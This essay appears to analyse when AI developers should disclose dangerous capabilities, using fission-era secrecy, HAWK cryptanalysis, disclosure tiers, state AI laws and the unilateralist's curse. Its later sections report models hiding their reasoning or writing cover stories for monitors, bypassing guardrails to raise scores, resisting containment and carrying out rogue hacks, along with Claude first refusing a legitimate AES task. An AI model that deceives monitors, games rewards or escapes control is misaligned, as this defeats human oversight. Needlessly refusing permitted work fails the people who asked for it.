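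Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded to the idea with "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, because he had seen a telegram, opened by mistake, that read "Joliot's experiments secret". He guessed from the secrecy that Joliot was working on fission, and the campaign for secrecy began with that guess. He was right about Joliot's work, though the telegram may have been about something else, since Joliot's fission experiments had barely begun.

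Szilard had told Joliot in his letter to expect a cable if the Americans agreed on a plan, but weeks passed without one. Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning that he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but he did not ask for silence. In March, Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard's group had found the same thing and had asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. The cable finally went to Paris on 31 March. Under its proposal, authors would keep sending papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed to support the plan. Niels Bohr doubted it would work but went along with it.

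Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy in principle, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed for research on nuclear power. They also expected private copies to reach Germany anyway. And a mistaken American press release had led them to think the news was already out.

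On 7 April the French team sent off an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, and the Columbia group's estimate of two had made a chain reaction look barely possible. The French estimate was too high, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was, and it convinced many physicists. One of them warned the British government, and others wrote to two German ministries. Weart concludes that the publication set off official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

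This case is much firmer evidence than Zawahiri's message that a publication can start a weapons programme, because the letters followed so closely. It is weaker evidence that a pact would have held for long, because although few laboratories could do the experiment, two had already done it within weeks of each other. By February 1940, groups in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had each worked out, without publishing, that a reactor was possible if they could find a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. A pact might still have gained months, which could have been valuable with a war starting in September 1939.

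### The graphite measurement

American physicists did eventually censor themselves. Szilard withheld a paper of his own in February 1940, and in May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back one that predicted the element later named plutonium. That summer, without government involvement, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, got journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers, promising that these would be published later under the original date.

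Self-censorship depends on authors recognising what they have found. In June, before Breit could intervene, two physicists at Berkeley published an important paper on the first step towards making plutonium. They published it because they had not seen the connection with fission.

The best argument for the silence comes from a measurement that Fermi and a colleague made in the spring of 1940. They found that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons for graphite, a cheap form of carbon, to serve as a moderator. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but a senior colleague persuaded him to withhold it. German physicists later decided that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

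Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give good reason to doubt this. They went back to the German reports and recalculated the measurements, which physicists express in millibarns, a unit for how likely a nucleus is to capture a neutron:

| | Carbon's absorption, in millibarns |
|---|---|
| Fermi and Anderson, April 1940 | 3.0 |
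| Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | 7.5 |
| Highest value at which German theory allowed a chain reaction | 7.8 |
| Modern calculation | 3.2 |

Walther Bothe's figure was too high partly because his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. But Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, reported the boron in April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment. The German army knew about the boron when it ruled out graphite in February 1942, and it did so because nobody in Germany could make purer carbon in quantity. Imports of American petroleum coke, the raw material for the best graphite, had stopped in January 1940, and the steel industry needed the coke that was available. The Americans had nearly given up on graphite too before they found an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania.

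The Germans would therefore have learned from Fermi's number in 1940 what they instead learned from Hanle in 1941. With an earlier start they might have looked harder for a purer source, but it's hard to see where they would have found one. Although the number stayed secret, the secrecy probably made little difference.

Silence also kept results from scientists who could have used them. Weart notes that the British, and the French physicists who had fled to England, also thought carbon was an unlikely choice, and Fermi's number could have corrected them. In Germany the army distributed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly that Hanle had found the boron.

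Turner's plutonium paper may be a better example of useful silence. Weart thinks publishing it could have given the Germans an essential clue, though this can't be tested.

Another piece of evidence is a conversation among captured German physicists in 1945, after they heard about Hiroshima. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, said that if the Americans had a bomb, "they have been very clever in keeping it secret". *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) warns against inferring much from their surprise. Only some of the prisoners were talking, and the German programme shared knowledge so badly that one man's ignorance is weak evidence of what others knew.

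### Flerov and the missing papers

The American silence was less successful with an ally, the Soviet Union. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as a Soviet lieutenant, came across recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared, concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin.

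Flerov had reason to expect an American response to his own work. In June 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, and no American had responded. The American physicist Herbert York later counted this silence among the things that convinced the Russians that there was a big secret project.

Flerov's letter to Stalin probably changed very little. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Flerov had already sent pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb to Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project, and had received no answer.

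Soviet spies had already begun reporting on the British and American nuclear efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, and their reports made the Kremlin take its own nuclear scientists more seriously, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*. One source was John Cairncross, a British official who, according to *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement*, had been supplying secret documents since Moscow sent out a questionnaire on the subject that summer. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998) describes the extraordinary amount of detail in documents that Russian intelligence released in 1992. Flerov returned to nuclear research in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed what he suspected.

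Published science had also helped draw attention to the military potential of atomic energy. In February 1941, more than a year before Flerov wrote, Maslov urged military research on it in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), citing recent papers, most of them foreign.

Flerov's inference still matters because it was correct and required only a few journals and knowledge of the field. A frontier developer could leave the same kind of gap. If it publishes a cybersecurity score for every model for three years and then omits one, a competitor will wonder why.

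### When a secret is likely to last

The fission secrets lasted longest when few people knew them, when those people acted before anyone had published, and when outsiders could not tell that anything was missing.

A secret becomes much harder to keep as more people learn it. Suppose each person who knows it has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 10 people, the secret has a 90% chance of surviving the year. With 500 people, that chance is below 1%, and the chance of surviving even a month is about 66%. In the earlier example of an easy cyberattack, a warning added 3.4 successful attacks because attackers would otherwise have needed three months to notice the possibility. If the news leaks after one month, silence prevents only 1.1 of those attacks, and defenders also lose a month.

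Trying to suppress information late can be worse than not trying. Lewis and colleagues point out that a public argument over whether to release information also publicises it, and that bad actors can learn from the argument which approaches experts fear. In 2011 a Dutch scientist presented work on bird flu at a conference. An American advisory board later recommended against publishing the work, and governments and the World Health Organization spent months debating the matter.

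Bostrom writes that "Secrets have a special allure", and that an adversary who discovers an attempt at concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, which he calls rather dull. It became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. One bestseller doesn't prove that bans usually fail, because we rarely hear about the books that were successfully suppressed. The government also started very late, when the book was already written and its author wanted it published.

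Frontier developers in 2026 meet these conditions poorly. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources to describe unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said the models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release the models safely.

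A competitor hardly needed the leak, because an Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone following AI could see results that no public model had produced, whereas Flerov had to notice what was missing from the journals.

The sources' motives also matter, since several feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Employees have more reason to call a journalist if they think a silence protects the company rather than the public.

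The leaks mostly revealed that powerful models existed and roughly how strong they were. Mills's report gave no method and named no broken algorithm. Nine days later the *Financial Times* had the cryptography story, but the companies could still withhold the algorithms and the attacks when they confirmed it. News of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, had also leaked before its announcement. A developer would be unwise to plan on keeping the existence of a striking capability secret for more than a few months, though details known only to a small team may stay secret much longer.

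### Christiano's case for telling people

Even a silence that holds may do more harm than good, and Paul Christiano argues in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that it usually does. He wrote the piece at the request of ARC Evals, a group that tests what AI models can do. He was not a neutral judge, because he had encouraged the group's creation, though he says he supported it because he already held this view. He wants testers to share their tasks, their results and frank accounts of models' strengths and weaknesses, along with small design improvements when these are hard to separate from the results.

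Christiano first argues that people underestimate AI systems, and that this makes them careless. How well a developer guards a model against theft depends partly on what it thinks a thief could do with the model, so underestimating the model leads to weak security. Even a cautious developer may wrongly assume that its model can't tell a test from real use, and so trust the results of tests that the model recognized. Governments also respond to what AI can demonstrably do. Christiano expects information about capabilities to drive policy more than anything else, unless a dramatic accident happens first.

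He then argues that disclosure mostly informs the people who need to be more careful. Officials and outside scientists depend on written evidence, while the people advancing AI fastest learn little from it.

Disclosure may still speed up progress, but he thinks the damage is smaller than it looks, partly because he guesses that for each day lost to faster work on AI agents, half a day is regained later. He also guesses that a day will be worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, because researchers will have more realistic systems to study and governments will be paying attention. If both guesses are right, the half day regained makes up for the day lost. If no time is regained, the whole day is lost, while if 0.9 days are regained, the speedup produces a net gain of 0.8 days at today's value.

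Christiano thinks better understanding could reduce the risk from AI by tens of percent. His "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times the harm from accelerating AI. If sharing cut the risk by 30%, for example, the harm would be equivalent to raising the risk by 3% to 6%. He offers no data for the ratio. He is also concerned mainly with AI systems that escape human control, so his estimate leaves out the risk that a criminal will read the same report and learn what to try.

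### The case against drawing attention

Some people who worry about the same danger reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that far more people are building powerful AI than are trying to make it safe, and that the builders have far more money, so almost any published insight will help the builders more, even if it comes from a safety researcher. They care about which side gains more, so they don't think helping both sides is enough to justify publishing.

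They also reject the reply that an idea is already public, for much the same reason as Bostrom. Suppose 85% of the researchers who could use a technique have heard of it, but only a few are thinking about it this month. Another prominent article would reach some of the remaining 15% and remind the other 85%. Labelling the technique dangerous doesn't help, because the label also identifies it as powerful. The strictest version of this view would confine nearly all ideas about AI to private conversations among trusted researchers.

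The two sides disagree about some facts. Christiano assumes that builders already know most of what a disclosure would contain and are short of chips and trained people rather than ideas. His opponents think builders overlook useful ideas all the time. He expects companies and governments to become more careful as they learn more, while his opponents expect companies, at least, to use what they learn to go faster. The two sides also disagree partly because they have different kinds of disclosure in mind, and a test score gives a builder much less to work with than a new way of understanding how models think.

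Events since 2024 have given each side some support. OpenAI's response to the Navier–Stokes rumour counts against Christiano's view that builders learn little from news.

The claim that people underestimate models has held up much better, even for people with direct access to them. When Anthropic asked Claude to improve the known attacks on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, Claude at first refused because it thought the task was impossible. A researcher kept insisting, and Claude then found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. If the researcher had accepted the refusal, Anthropic would have sincerely told the world that its model could not do this. According to Anthropic, in one year language models went from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed.

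Christiano's warning about tests also seems to have been right. Mills's sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. But Christiano had expected that AI agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking. By November 2026, insiders were describing models that bypassed safety guardrails to get a higher score. That removes one of his reasons for being relaxed about faster progress in agents, though it does not weaken his case for measuring them.

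There also isn't much sign yet of the slowdown he expected to follow early investment. In late 2026, the models were still advancing fast enough to alarm the people building them. If companies do slow down, it may be because of safety problems rather than a shortage of easy improvements.

It is harder to tell whether information has made institutions more careful. OpenAI adopted new safety requirements in 2026, and its chief executive endorsed a proposal for limits across the industry. But by then, unreleased models had caused serious incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Christiano had set such shocks aside in his argument, and they may have done more than any published evaluation to make institutions more careful.

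Silence also means outsiders can't tell a safe model from an untested one. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the results of its safety tests. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* points out that during those weeks nobody outside the company could be sure whether Google had run any tests or whether the model had dangerous abilities. The article argues that a company whose model can explain new routes to biological weapons should immediately tell officials and biosecurity experts, since they have to prepare.

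This evidence supports Christiano's view on reports of what models can and can't do, but his opponents' view on news of a spectacular success. No evidence since 2023 supports a figure as definite as 5 to 10.

### An alarm that nobody could check

In 2013, researchers announced a supposed new botulinum toxin and said that existing antitoxins did not work against it, but they withheld its sequence, which would have let other laboratories test the claim. An attacker could learn from the announcement what to look for, while most defenders had no data to work with.

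The alarm was mistaken, and the secrecy delayed the correction. If the alarm had been right, the secrecy would have slowed work on a treatment. Lewis and colleagues think the worst realistic outcome of publication was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, since earlier weapons programmes had struggled to spread even very lethal toxins. If so, at least limited disclosure may have been better.

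In a commentary, a scientist named Keim called it unethical to impede competing researchers for personal, professional or commercial reasons. Nothing suggests that the toxin's discoverers had such motives, but withholding data protects both the public and a scientist's lead over competitors.

The joint statement on cryptography in December 2026 also raised an alarm without giving the evidence. In this case, though, the US government had the findings and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had publicly vouched for them, so people who needed to act could rely on an opinion other than the companies' own.

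The harms of complete silence are harder to see. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a virus they had altered to control mice could kill vaccinated animals. Critics thought they should not have published a result that might apply to smallpox. Others credited the paper with showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough, and with prompting work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of scientists who had quietly destroyed their virus stocks after similar unexpected results. If those stories are true, another laboratory could repeat the accident without any warning, and nobody would have started work on a treatment.

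### HAWK

With HAWK, the information reached the defenders in time. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message comes from its sender. Its designers hoped the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would adopt it as a standard that could resist quantum computers. By May 2026, it was one of the nine remaining candidates.

Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher guiding it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The attack exploits a hidden symmetry in HAWK's underlying mathematical structure. For the smallest version, which the designers had published as a target for code-breakers, the attack cut the work needed to recover a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the released code needs under four hours on a large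 server. The attack also made the two versions meant for real use much weaker, but breaking them remains impractical.

Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June, which gave them weeks to check it and look for a repair. Doubling the size of the keys would have restored HAWK's security but made it uncompetitive. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. NIST now lists it as withdrawn.

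Keeping quiet would have achieved very little, since nobody was using HAWK. Others were also close to finding the weakness. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) reported one attempt, a method for recovering the key that relied on four unproven assumptions. Two other cryptographers had already shown that the right kind of symmetry would weaken the scheme, and one of them thought in hindsight that only a modest step was missing.

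Ducas added that a human reached similar results later that week. This suggests a rediscovery time of days, but only if that person did not know of Claude's success. Someone who did know would have had a very good pointer, the knowledge that a search many experts had abandoned would succeed.

But silence could have done serious harm. If NIST had chosen HAWK, software makers would have started building it into their products, and each year of adoption would have made HAWK slower to replace and a published attack more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged in July that the easy case would not last, and asked how researchers should respond if a model broke cryptography that people were already using. The companies had to answer that question within five months.

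## Choosing what to disclose, to whom, and who decides

A developer that finds a dangerous capability can publish everything or say nothing, but most of the sensible choices lie in between. Tiered disclosure gives different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted experts and to those who can fix the problem. One way to choose is to start with the smallest group that could prevent the harm, and to tell a wider group only if doing so would prevent more harm than it adds. In practice, a developer would ask:

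1. Who can fix the problem or defend against it? They should hear first and in the most detail.
2. Who outside the company can check the claim?
3. Does anyone else have to act, and what is the least they need to know to do so?
4. When will someone review the decision, and what would change it?

Crawford and colleagues point out that telling one key researcher about an idea can bring almost all the benefit of sharing it while avoiding most of the risk. When many people have to act, the developer needs to make some kind of public statement, and each kind has a weakness.

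| Option | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Anyone can check the claim or build a defence | Attackers and rivals get the method |
| Publish after a fix or a deadline | Defenders get a head start | A head start is little use if there is no fix |
| Publish a summary and give experts the details | Independent people can check the claim | Experts outside the chosen group cannot |
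| Report only that a model passed a threshold | The method stays secret | It is still a pointer, and few defenders can act on it |
| Tell only those who can fix the problem | Few attackers hear of it | Users cannot protect themselves in the meantime |
| Tell nobody | There is no pointer, unless people notice the silence | Nobody prepares and nobody checks |

A developer can also combine these approaches. Anthropic gave HAWK's designers advance notice and then published everything. With Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations early access to a model so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar one.

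### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* covers reports on tests of what AI models can do in biology. It sorts the contents of a report by who should see them, and marks the items whose tier may depend on the test result.

| | Public | Trusted networks | Private |
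|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees it | Anyone | Government agencies, selected researchers, other developers, key suppliers | Those responsible for safeguards, such as the developer and sometimes government agencies |
| Usual contents | Research question, scientific field, general method, participants' backgrounds, scores on public tests, limitations | Detailed methods | Training data, private test sets |
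| Contents that may move with the result | Models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings | Full accounts of how an attack might happen, detailed interpretation, techniques for getting more out of the model | Specific weaknesses in a model |

The scheme is precautionary because evaluators share information more widely only when they are highly confident that this won't create an information or attention hazard. Bostrom, by contrast, thought the best response to a hazard was often to ignore it.

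The advice is hard to follow for a model that the public can already use. The Forum recommends naming such a model so that outside security experts can help, but it also says evaluators should not publish that a particular model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A company can avoid the conflict by fixing the weakness before it names the model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

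The Forum's experts also disagreed about whether to publish techniques for getting more out of a model, such as giving it extra tools. Many wanted them to be public. The Forum reserved the details for trusted networks but suggested that a company could publish how many hours it spent on these techniques. Outsiders could then better judge how hard the testers tried, but rivals could also learn how much effort to plan for.

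Letting the result decide the tier has another drawback, because a missing item can reveal the result, much as the missing physics papers alerted Flerov. Suppose 10% of a company's tests find a dangerous ability, and the company withholds the main finding in 80% of those cases. It also withholds 10% of its harmless findings, perhaps to protect commercial secrets. When a finding is missing, the chance that the ability is dangerous is then 47%. If the company published every harmless finding, a missing finding would prove that the ability is dangerous.

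### When a developer says its model can't

The Forum also reports that some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability than when they find it has one. Developers use claims of inability in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A description of how a model failed is less likely to help an attacker, and outsiders need the details to look for mistakes.

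Such mistakes are easy to make, as Claude's initial refusal to attack the weakened version of AES showed. Someone who could read the prompts behind a claim that a model can't do something might notice that the testers gave up too soon.

Disclosing a model's failures also has risks. An attacker who reads that a model managed every step of a task except one learns which step still needs a skilled person, and the next model may be able to do that step.

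The larger problem arises when a model passes a danger threshold. The Forum says researchers may then choose to keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something like an overall risk level. That would leave hospitals, independent scientists and software maintainers outside the trusted networks with the least information about the models that most threaten them, so they couldn't tell whether a warning was accurate or exaggerated. Companies could also claim dangerous abilities with less evidence, and such claims can be good advertising because they suggest to customers and investors that a model is powerful.

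An outsider who checks the result can make up for some of this, as the National Cyber Security Centre did with the December cryptography claim. But the outsider has to be free to say that a company is wrong, and a trusted network of mostly other developers may not have that freedom.

### Reporting only that a model passed a threshold

A company could keep gaps in its reports from revealing its results by always reporting the same basic fact, such as whether a model has passed a set threshold. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, suggest a similar policy for reports between developers. Developers would promptly tell each other about unexpected or important cases of unintended model behavior. They would report dangerous capabilities only when a model passed certain thresholds, and would wait until deployment to share more.

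They suggest that the thresholds could be high because detailed results might lead competitors to rush their own releases or cut back on safety. For example, if the threshold on a hacking test is 80 and a model's score rises from 20 to 75, rivals aren't told about the improvement.

Defenders who relied on the same reports would hear nothing either. If the score rises by 5 points a month and defences take six months to build, they need to know when it reaches 50. A threshold high enough to avoid alarming rivals may therefore leave defenders too little time, which is a good reason to report to governments earlier than to competitors.

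When the company files a threshold report, it reveals that the ability is possible, though it withholds the method. Shevlane and colleagues themselves repeat the saying that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. How much the report gives away depends on how narrowly it describes the ability.

A threshold fixed in advance does have one clear advantage over the Forum's tiers, because the company can't decide what to report after seeing the result. Waiting until deployment to say more is harder to defend now, because the models that found December's cryptographic weaknesses had not been deployed.

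### Deadlines, and dangers without a patch

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and publishes once there is a fix or a deadline has passed. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If they fix the flaw in that time, the team usually publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles many such reports in the United States, normally allows 45 days.

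Without a deadline, a maker could ignore the report for years, since its customers suffer most of the harm and don't know about the flaw. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, and publication gives customers a reason to install the fix.

In July 2025, Project Zero also began publishing a pointer about a week after reporting each flaw, giving the affected product and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. It wanted to alert companies that build on other people's software and often pass fixes on late. These announcements may be riskier now that an attacker can use an AI model to search the named product for the flaw. AI also makes the extra 30 days less useful because, as Bagnall warned, a model can help an attacker work out the flaw from the fix.

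A disclosure deadline suits a flaw that can be patched, because the details become less dangerous as people install the fix. Waiting may achieve nothing when there is no patch. If a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, publishing the details will be just as harmful after 90 days, and possibly more so, because more people will have models good enough to use them. There is also no manufacturer to pressure into releasing a fix.

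Replacing cryptography falls in between, since a remedy exists but takes a long time to install. If Anthropic and OpenAI had set a 90-day disclosure deadline when they issued their joint statement, it would expire on 5 March 2027, quite possibly before they had replaced their own cryptography, let alone everyone else's.

The Forum suggests that evaluators could share a model's weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset time such as 12 months. This works for a model that runs only on a company's servers, because the company can block dangerous answers or retire the model. For a capability that nobody can patch, it makes more sense to set a date for reviewing the secrecy than to disclose automatically. Reviewers could ask whether defences are ready and whether an open-weight model now has the same capability.

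### What the law requires

The law limits developers' choices about what to disclose. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 (the text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). New York's version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is very similar, partly because the governor reportedly threatened to veto the original bill or replace it entirely with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

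The table lists the main duties of the largest developers. In the two American laws, these are companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published in July 2025; the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026 |
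| Tell the public | A safety framework and, when deploying a model, a summary of its catastrophic risks | The same | Summaries of the safety framework and of each model's risks, where needed to assess or reduce those risks |
| Tell authorities in confidence | Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | The same | The full framework and a full report on each model |
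| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| May withhold from the public | Trade secrets and details that affect the company's cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | Details that would weaken safety measures, and sensitive commercial information |

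Neither American law clearly required Anthropic and OpenAI to reveal what they found in December. The public reports are due when a company deploys a model, and these models were unreleased. A discovery alone doesn't qualify as a "critical safety incident", which has to involve death or injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

The finding might have belonged in the confidential summary of risks from internal use, but even that is doubtful. Both laws count expert help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They count a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes control. A model that helps a person break the internet's encryption could therefore fall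 outside the definition, however much damage resulted.

These gaps have already mattered. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that SB 53 did not cover that year's hack involving OpenAI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, concludes that California still has to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the governor had ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, ways to expand incident reporting. The requirements could also shrink, because a federal task force is targeting California's AI laws.

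New York has prepared to enforce its law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers can already register and that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be fined. Later violations can cost up to $3 million each.

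Both states allow redactions but attach conditions. The California law, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a developer to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full text for five years. The developer doesn't have to send the full text to the state. Trade secrets and public safety are both valid reasons for a redaction, so readers depend on the description to know which one applies. But a precise description can also help attackers. If a company says it removed three pages about one kind of attack to protect the public, attackers learn what to look into.

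The public will learn little from the confidential reports, because both states exempt them from public-records requests. California will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Both states also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. So a company may be able to keep quiet about a dangerous ability, but it would break the law by knowingly denying that it had found one that poses such a risk.

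### The unilateralist's curse

The law leaves most of these choices to whoever has the information, which may be several people who disagree. Suppose ten researchers know of a result too dangerous to publish. Each decides independently whether to publish it and has a 10% chance of wrongly choosing to. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes.

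*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) named the problem. It arises even if everyone involved wants only the common good, because the person who most underestimates the harm is the most likely to act. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse", in which the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since every other bidder valued the item less.

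Joliot's refusal to delay publication in 1939 shows how one dissenter can defeat a plan that many others support. Crawford and colleagues describe an even starker case from biology, in which New Zealand's government rejected a proposal to control rabbits with a virus, but the virus began to spread in 1997 anyway. The authorities believe farmers smuggled it in.

The risk is 65% only if the researchers make their mistakes independently. If they trained together and read the same evidence, they will often make the same mistake, and the risk is lower. If they always agree, it is 10%.

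It also depends on the rule they follow. In a comment on Crawford and colleagues' guide, Lewis advises people to consult someone else about such decisions, because they are hard to judge and people make mistakes. The table compares this advice with other rules, again assuming that everyone, including each person consulted, has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

| Rule | Chance of publishing what should stay secret | Chance of withholding what people need to know |
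|---|---|---|
| Any of the ten may publish | 65% | Almost zero |
| Any of the ten may publish if one outsider agrees | 10% | Almost zero |
| At least six of the ten must agree | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All ten must agree | Almost zero | 65% |

A second opinion removes most of the danger and takes little effort, provided that the other person doesn't share the first one's assumptions. Voting works even better in theory, but the ten have to know about each other and accept the result, and researchers at competing companies may not know who else has made the same discovery. Requiring everyone to agree leaves the curse in place, because it only shifts the final say from the most optimistic person to the most pessimistic.

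Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not clearly support this principle, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. Many people who published against the wishes of their peers, such as whistleblowers, turned out to be right. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that not all agents are subject to the curse, because those who know about it can allow for it by demanding stronger reasons before they act alone. In the example, each researcher would have to cut their chance of error from 10% to about 1% to bring the group's risk down to 10%.

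### When only one company knows

A company that alone holds a discovery can impose silence unilaterally, although people usually cite the unilateralist's curse as a reason to stay silent. Because nobody else can publish the result, a 10% chance that the company wrongly chooses silence is a 10% chance that banks and hospitals miss a warning they need. If ten people hold the information and any of them may publish, the warning is missed only if all ten make that mistake.

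The company's mistakes are also likely to favor silence, because it might lose customers or attract regulation if it speaks. These pressures affect everyone who works there, so a vote among ten employees who own shares won't cancel out a bias they all have.

One argument for silence is that a company can still publish later, whereas publication can't be undone. This argument is strongest when defenders can safely wait. If criminals discover the same flaw in the meantime, the damage they do can't be undone either.

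A sole holder of the information can make its judgement less risky by consulting people with different interests, such as a government agency or the organisations that would suffer from an attack. Consulting them makes a leak more likely, but it also lets someone who doesn't benefit from the silence object to it.

### Conjecture's internal policy

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published rules for such decisions in 2022. They cover information that could speed up the development of very powerful AI, and they explicitly exclude anything that would merely embarrass the company. Staff classify each project as secret (only named individuals may know about it), private (only named groups may know about it) or public. Each secret or private project has a document listing who knows about it and what they may say to others.

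Conjecture takes attention hazards unusually seriously. It tells staff not to reveal that it is using, or even interested in using, a particular technique for training AI faster. The technique is already public, so Conjecture treats revealing its interest as the hazard.

One person, the "infohazard coordinator", has access to every secret and private project. Anyone can ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Opening a project up is much harder:

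- *From secret to private:* every member of the project and the coordinator must agree.
- *From private to public:* every member must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted people outside the company.

The lists are kept short because each added person makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 21%. Anyone, including senior managers, who deliberately breaks the rules loses their job.

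The policy settles who decides before a dispute arises, and its access lists make it possible to find out who knows a secret. Outside advisers have a say before anything becomes public, which reduces the risk that the company will publish something because its own staff are too optimistic.

But under the rule of unanimity, one person's mistake can block a release, as the table shows. Suppose a project has five members, and they and the coordinator each have a 10% chance of wrongly opposing a release. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is 47%. No outsider reviews a decision to keep a project secret, and the secrecy does not expire, although project leaders check the access lists every quarter.

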